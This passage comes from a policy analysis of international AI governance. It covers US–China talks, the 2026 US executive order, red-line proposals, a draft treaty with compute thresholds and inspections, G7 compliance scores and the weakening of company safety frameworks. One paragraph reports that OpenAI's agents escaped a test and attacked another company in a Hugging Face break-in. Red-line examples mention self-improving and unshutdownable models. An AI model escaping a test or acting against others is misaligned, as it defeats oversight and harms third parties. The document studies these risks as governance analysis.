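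The talks could still become more substantial. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describing the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He named no rule that China would accept for its own developers, and the American government had told the Security Council a month earlier that it opposed global governance of AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

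### Early access to American models

At home, the United States relies mainly on voluntary access to models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has officials use a classified process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Trump expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or approval.

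Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only stated purpose of the early access is to identify which models are covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and only consult NIST, the government's standards institute. NIST's own testing centre has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but it isn't clear whether the two schemes will be connected.

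If a company offers the government a new model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March, officials might discover before the release that it can break into bank networks. They could warn the banks, and the Treasury clearinghouse set up by Trump's order could coordinate patches for software flaws. But the order doesn't let officials delay the release. They would have to persuade the company or use a different law. The government did the latter ten days after Trump signed the order, when it used export controls to stop foreigners using two Anthropic models.

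The European Commission hears about a model earlier than American officials do, often before training starts, and can restrict its sale, but it does not routinely get to test the model before release. In principle, it has more power to act than they do, but weaker evidence to act on.

### Pax Silica

The United States has focused on supply chains in its work with partners. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

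None of this limits what a model may do, but it is connected to frontier risk through hardware. In July the State Department invited bids to build a platform that records the origin of chips and minerals and speeds their shipment, with a pilot at Panama's ports. The aim is commercial and strategic, but governments that wanted to enforce a limit on training would also need to know where the chips went.

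### How much each agreement would cover

The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15% and all other countries together 10%. An agreement without the United States would therefore cover at most about a quarter of that computing power.

The panel's count of notable models in 2025 (59 American, 35 Chinese and 13 from elsewhere) gives a second measure. The ranges below are wide because neither measure separates the other G7 countries from the rest of the world.

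| Agreement | Share of computing power, by location | Share of notable models, by origin |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule | At most 10% | At most 12% |
| G7 agreement | 75–85% | 55–67% |
| US–China agreement | About 90% | About 88% |

China has a much larger share of the models than of the computing power, so a G7 agreement looks considerably weaker when measured by models. The table also understates the EU's importance. The AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the computers are, so it reaches most of the leading American developers. The table may overstate the importance of a US–China agreement, which would cover most of the computers but, on present evidence, would place no duties on the companies that use them.

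Location is an imperfect measure for other reasons. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in a third country, and the centre's computing power then counts as that country's. The American chip rules of November were partly aimed at this kind of remote access. Much of the computing power in the estimate may be serving customers rather than training new models. The list can include only supercomputers that researchers know about, so a secret military facility would be missing. After a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on far smaller machines that no list of supercomputers would include.

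The figures are most useful for deciding which countries have to take part. Any limit on very large training runs needs American participation, and it would be hard to keep American support for long unless China also took part.

### The call for red lines

The best-known proposal for binding limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA and another non-profit, The Future Society, launched at the UN in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit under any circumstances, with robust enforcement. Its supporters include the Chinese developer Z.ai, which also signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed as an individual.

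The organisers don't endorse particular red lines, but they give examples:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI;
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- releasing models that help someone develop weapons of mass destruction;
- building models that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- building models that nobody can shut down immediately if control is lost.

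Governments have already accepted some of the proposed limits. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding would extend that principle to other major military operations.

Other examples would need much more work. One would prohibit a model from improving itself without "explicit human authorization", but a company could argue that its engineers' approval met that condition, so the limit would prohibit accidents more than deliberate projects. The campaign also suggests prohibiting the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that find unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Whether an agent met that description could depend less on the model than on how quickly a hospital or water company installs updates.

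The organisers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body that verifies compliance. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. The campaign has engaged with diplomats from more than 20 countries, but by early December governments had not agreed on any red lines with the enforcement it wanted. The nine states that signed the Paris Call, which cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", did not commit to negotiating a treaty either.

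### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is closer to ordinary diplomacy. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand", Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

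The G20 suits this better than the G7 in one respect, because its members include the United States, China and the EU, which together have at least 90% of the computing power in the UN estimate. But the G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the Compact might be another statement of principles. Whether a draft includes "independent checks" matters because a government that accepted them would have to let someone examine its developers.

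The EU also wants a global agreement but has not persuaded Trump. Amodei's suggestion to the Security Council, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, is narrower than either and might be a more realistic start.

### A draft treaty with inspectors

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a far stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would bar anyone from building AI that greatly surpasses humans until this can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement.

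The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers could train models with 10^22 to 10^24 operations only under monitoring. The 100-billion-parameter model that fell just below the EU threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, would be at nine times the draft's limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, because greater efficiency would let developers do more within the limit.

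**Verification.** Governments would register AI chips and move larger clusters into facilities that inspectors can monitor. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Some arithmetic shows why it is so low. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. Sixteen of them would reach the prohibited level after:

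10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A cheater with one unregistered cluster would need years to reach the higher threshold. Sixty such clusters working together would reach it in about a month, so inspectors would also have to look for groups of small sites. The lower threshold of 10^22 operations is easier to evade, since a single cluster would reach it in about 18 days. Whistleblowers and each country's intelligence services would support the inspectors.

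Penalties for a violation would escalate from measures such as trade restrictions to disabling the facility as a last resort. This is the most alarming part of the draft, because a mistaken report about a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of crisis that the US–China channel is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

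### The main objections

How easily anyone could verify a limit depends on what governments limit. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check a limit on computing power more easily than most red lines, which would require them to test what a model can do. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one every year as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10^24. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary research, or control research into better methods, which is harder to detect.

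Inspection would also reveal secrets. American officials would want a register of Chinese chips to enforce export controls, so China might suspect that safety was a pretext. Negotiators could limit what inspectors pass on, perhaps to whether a training run exceeded the threshold, but that would help only if both governments trusted the inspectors.

Countries might cheat on a binding limit, as some have cheated on earlier treaties. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which has no inspectors, and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. Supporters of red lines prefer the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of agents, all of the *declared* stockpiles. Inspections made cheating harder but not impossible. In one respect AI would be easier to police than chemical weapons, because a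 large training run normally takes weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to notice it. But a thief can copy a finished model in far less time.

A treaty led by the United States and China would let two governments decide what the other 191 UN members may train. A freeze would also favour companies that already have strong models, since nobody could legally train a new rival. Supporters can answer that two countries already have nine-tenths of the computing power of the largest machines without any treaty. That is accurate, but it is a weak reason to write the imbalance into law. Other countries would probably demand guaranteed access to existing models and a vote on any change to the limits.

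The proposals differ greatly in how much people would lose. The general abilities that make a model dangerous also help it find drugs and fix software, so a limit on training would delay both. A limit of 10^24 operations would end frontier training as companies now practise it, while a ban on AI control of nuclear launches would have almost no effect on medicine. People who think a catastrophic loss of control is likely within a few years may accept the training limit, but those who put the chance at one in a thousand probably will not. Better inspectors would do little to change either group's mind.

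### Do the G7 and EU measures prepare for binding limits?

The EU's measures would be useful preparation for binding international limits. Providers covered by EU rules already estimate their training compute, notify the Commission when they cross a threshold and justify their safeguards in a model report. An international inspectorate would need much the same information. The EU code also contains working definitions of loss of control and of a capable attacker, which negotiators could borrow. If governments ever adopted something like the MIRI draft, the Commission would no longer receive notices about new models above 10^25 operations, because such models would be banned, but its staff would already know how to check estimates of training compute.

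The G7 code would contribute less, because the OECD collects descriptions of company practice but does not verify them. The G7's members would contribute more through their testing institutes, which are learning through the Network how to get comparable results. A red line on biological or cyber abilities could not be enforced without that skill.

These measures could take the place of stricter ones. A government under pressure after an incident can point to a code it has already endorsed, and companies that have paid for one set of procedures have reason to resist another. There is little sign of this so far. The American government rejects new global structures because it wants to keep its lead and freedom of action, and it would presumably do so even without the G7 code.

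Under a binding agreement, the American and Chinese governments would promise to restrain their own developers and let others check that they do. Neither the G7 code nor the EU code provides this. Under its current scheme, the US government asks companies for 30 days' access, and they can refuse.

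## Do commitments made in these forums change what developers do?

Commitments made in these forums have changed what some developers publish. There is much less evidence that they have changed how developers build and release models, and the main studies do not measure whether risk has fallen.

It helps to keep four questions apart:

- Did the government do what it pledged?
- Did the company publish what it promised?
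- Did the company follow what it published?
- Did the risk fall?

Whether governments keep their commitments, whether companies comply, and whether AI models become safer are separate questions. Ministers could set up a reporting scheme on time, and a company could submit a report and do everything it promised there, but if the company had promised little, its models would be no safer.

### Do G7 governments keep their promises?

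The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals, has scored members' compliance with summit promises since 1996. Its analysts choose about 20 commitments from each summit and search public documents and news reports for action over the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage:

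percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

In 2025, for example, leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was 0.75, which converts to 88%. The scale is generous, because the score would still have been 50% if all eight had only started work.

The latest compliance scores cover the period to 1 June 2026. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives members an average of 80% on the 20 commitments assessed, out of 148 made. Members scored 88% on a promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Scores were higher for the previous summit. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives 92% overall and 94% for the one AI promise assessed, which was on equal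 opportunities at work.

None of the 20 commitments that the analysts chose from 2025 was about frontier risk, and they had few such commitments to choose from. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 47 commitments in that summit's main AI statement, and only eight of them recognised any risk. One of the closest to frontier safety was a promise to raise awareness of the G7's reporting framework.

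Kirton puts average compliance with AI commitments at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the AI average covers only four commitments, and *G7 France* gives 74% for a wider set of 22 digital commitments. The 2023 commitment, which scored 100%, was for ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year. Ministers could do that themselves, and anyone could check that they had, so the score is evidence that they followed through but not that any developer changed what it does.

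The scores also lack a baseline, so a government that had budgeted for AI programmes before the summit would get the same +1 as one that created them because of it.

### Did companies publish what they promised?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments on their promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. None scored higher than a B−, and six got an F, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* in Journal of Cyber Policy.

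By late 2025, the commitments had 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Neither had published a full framework by June 2026.

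The Seoul commitments cannot have prompted all 12 frameworks. Several companies had been publishing such policies since September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But xAI released a draft on 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence that an international commitment changed a developer's behaviour is strongest for the publication of frameworks.

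The companies' published frameworks had little substance. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, with lower marks for wording like "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

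The benchmark is deliberately demanding, given that AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. A more useful figure may be 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any developer has already put in writing for each criterion. That is three times the median score.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little scores badly. Rankings can also vary with the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

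### Did companies follow what they published?

The most direct study of developers' conduct concerns a national pledge. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

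The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it did not describe what it did. The second explanation is quite likely for security, since a company may withhold details that could help an attacker. Some of the 11 companies, such as Salesforce, also have fewer valuable model weights to protect than a frontier developer. So the low security scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot check whether companies kept the promise than that companies broke it.

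Clear evidence of broken promises is rare but exists. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Grok 4 also scored above the cyber thresholds in an earlier draft of the framework. xAI dropped those thresholds from the version it released in August.

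A company that changes its framework can comply with the new text while doing less than it once promised. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared individual commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of about 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. When these additions are counted as changes, commitments that were weakened, removed or moved make up just under half of the total.

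Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts omitted 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Changes that weakened the frameworks were harder to find than improvements. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The second version made this optional, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned it.

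A weakening is not always a retreat, since a company may drop a test that turned out to be useless. The coding also involves judgment. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Using different AI coders changed the totals by a few percentage points but not the overall pattern.

The most important weakening is of the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the promise to stop that all four made at Seoul had no exception for competition.

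The July 2026 AI Safety Index is the newest broad assessment of company safety. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June and a company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

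Mistral came last in the index, even though it is based in the EU and signed the whole EU code. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, and the code lets Mistral send its safety framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full. Mistral may therefore be safer than its grade suggests, but customers have little evidence that it is.

### Did the risk fall?

Neither these studies nor a simple count of incidents can answer this question. If new safeguards halved the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds, but better models tripled the number of attempts, successful misuse would rise by half even though the safeguards worked. Better monitoring can also make the record look worse by revealing incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed.

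In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company, even though OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, reported under the G7 code and had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. This suggests that a high score for policies and disclosure is a poor predictor of whether staff will recognise a warning and act on it. It does not prove that the commitments were useless, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without them.

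### What changed after G7 reporting and the EU's duties began

Most of the evidence on G7 reporting comes from participants who told the OECD that it helped them internally. No published study seems to have compared their practices before and after they reported. It would be easy to add a question asking each organisation to name something it had changed because of the framework. The White House study similarly recommends a report six months after signing in which companies show what they did differently.

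Compliance with the EU's duty to publish a summary of training content was poor before the European Commission could impose fines. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, though many major providers had released updated models. Training data is not the main concern in frontier safety, but the result suggests that a legal duty achieves little until someone can enforce it.

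Smaller developers had also shown little visible reaction by September 2026. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million description pages, one million discussions and 73 million change records on Hugging Face. They found just over 1,500 explicit references to the AI Act. Statements about compliance were mostly about who was responsible, such as the downstream user, and seldom about how anyone complied. But a developer can follow the Act without mentioning it, and the Act's safety duties do not apply to most models on the platform.

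Zhu's study comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of safety frameworks. Zhu divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect and five months after the EU's duties began. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in revisions before that date and 67% in revisions after it. The share of weakenings went from 78% to 72%. There were only three documented revisions before the date and five after it, so neither difference means much.

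Some evidence suggests that law affects the content of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. One was Meta, whose 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu examined. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so the law is a more likely reason for the additions than the code, although Meta may have been catching up with its rivals.

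### Why it is hard to identify the cause

Willing companies tend to sign first. In the White House study, early signatories scored higher than later ones, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, had the six highest scores. Signing may have led the early signatories to do more, or they may have signed because they already did most of what the commitments required.

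*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The International AI Safety Report lists seven of them as signatories of the EU code by December 2025. Averaged over the index's 15 main topics, those seven score about 51% and the other six about 33%. Signing cannot explain most of this gap, because companies and researchers compiled the original evidence in May and June 2025, before the EU published the final code, although companies could add evidence until September. The companies that signed were probably more open to begin with, and IBM's score of 93% raises their average.

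Several regimes also call for a safety framework, and a developer can use the same one to keep its Seoul promise, answer the OECD's questions, follow the EU code and comply with SB 53. If the framework improves, it is hard to tell which of the four was responsible. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the Californian law, which is unusually clear evidence that the law prompted it, but most documents contain no such evidence.

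Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the companies themselves. A new commitment gives them a reason to write down what they were already doing, so a study based on documents would show an improvement even if nothing else had changed.

### What a better test would look like

Researchers could measure signatories and non-signatories in the same way before and after the signing, and compare how much each group improved. Suppose independent testers score how well companies protect their model weights. Signatories rise from 50 to 65 points and non-signatories from 35 to 45. Signatories were already 15 points ahead before signing and are 20 ahead afterward, so signing might explain the 5-point difference.

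This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate and the test stays the same. The transparency index adopted new indicators in 2025, which makes it harder to follow a company over time. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusual company can change the result.

Comparisons within a company would avoid some of these problems. xAI signed the EU code's safety chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. If signing matters, xAI should improve more on safety than on the other two, relative to companies that signed all three. Researchers could also compare models just above the EU's compute threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the extra duties that apply above the threshold.

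Better data on what companies do matter more than better statistics. The AI Office already receives updated frameworks from every signatory, so it could track which commitments companies weaken, as Zhu points out. It could also pick a few promises at random each year and check the records behind them, for example to see whether a company ran a test on the date it gave. Random checks would take less work than examining everything, and companies could not prepare only for the checks they expected.

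### Do voluntary codes prepare the way for law?

Supporters argue that voluntary codes let companies try out rules before legislators make them compulsory. Several provisions of the EU code fit this account.

| Provision | Company policies and Seoul, 2023–2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Some companies publish one, then the Seoul signatories promise to | Signatories must write one and send it to the AI Office |
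| Thresholds | Each company decides when a severe risk is intolerable | Each company sets measurable tiers and justifies them |
| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Continue only if the risk is acceptable |
| Timing | Assess risk before release and, "as appropriate", during training | Assess risk throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release |
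| Openness | Tell the public how the company applies the commitments | Give the AI Office the details, and publish a summary where necessary |

Most provisions became more exact along the way, but the public lost some access. The sequence does not prove that the drafters copied the Seoul text, though the AI Act required them to take international approaches into account. Negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so the voluntary commitments did not bring about the EU's duties. The companies' policies and the Seoul text contributed more to the details of how a developer could comply.

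California went further by making companies' own commitments legally enforceable. A large developer there must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to Stelling and colleagues. This makes the commitments more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to remove any that the law does not require. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum, perhaps based on the best practices companies have already adopted.

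G7 members could take a similar step with the reporting framework. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* suggests that the G7 encourage states to make reporting compulsory for organisations in their jurisdiction, either through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. The OECD's questionnaire would stay the same, but Meta could no longer ignore it in a country that adopted such a law.

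### Or do they delay it?

The opposing argument is that a voluntary code makes a problem look solved. The White House study warns that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Companies can then ask legislators for time to let the pledge work.

The White House commitments are this side's best example. Companies were to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal law requiring frontier developers to test their models, and President Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary access. Meanwhile, companies have loosened some of their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting alternative.

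Critics who blame the pledges for the delay would need evidence that Congress would otherwise have acted. That Congress would have done so seems doubtful, because the administration strongly opposes regulation for other reasons. The EU and California both passed laws while voluntary commitments were in place. A code probably speeds up lawmaking where legislators already want a law and need workable details, and gives legislators who don't want a law an excuse not to pass one.
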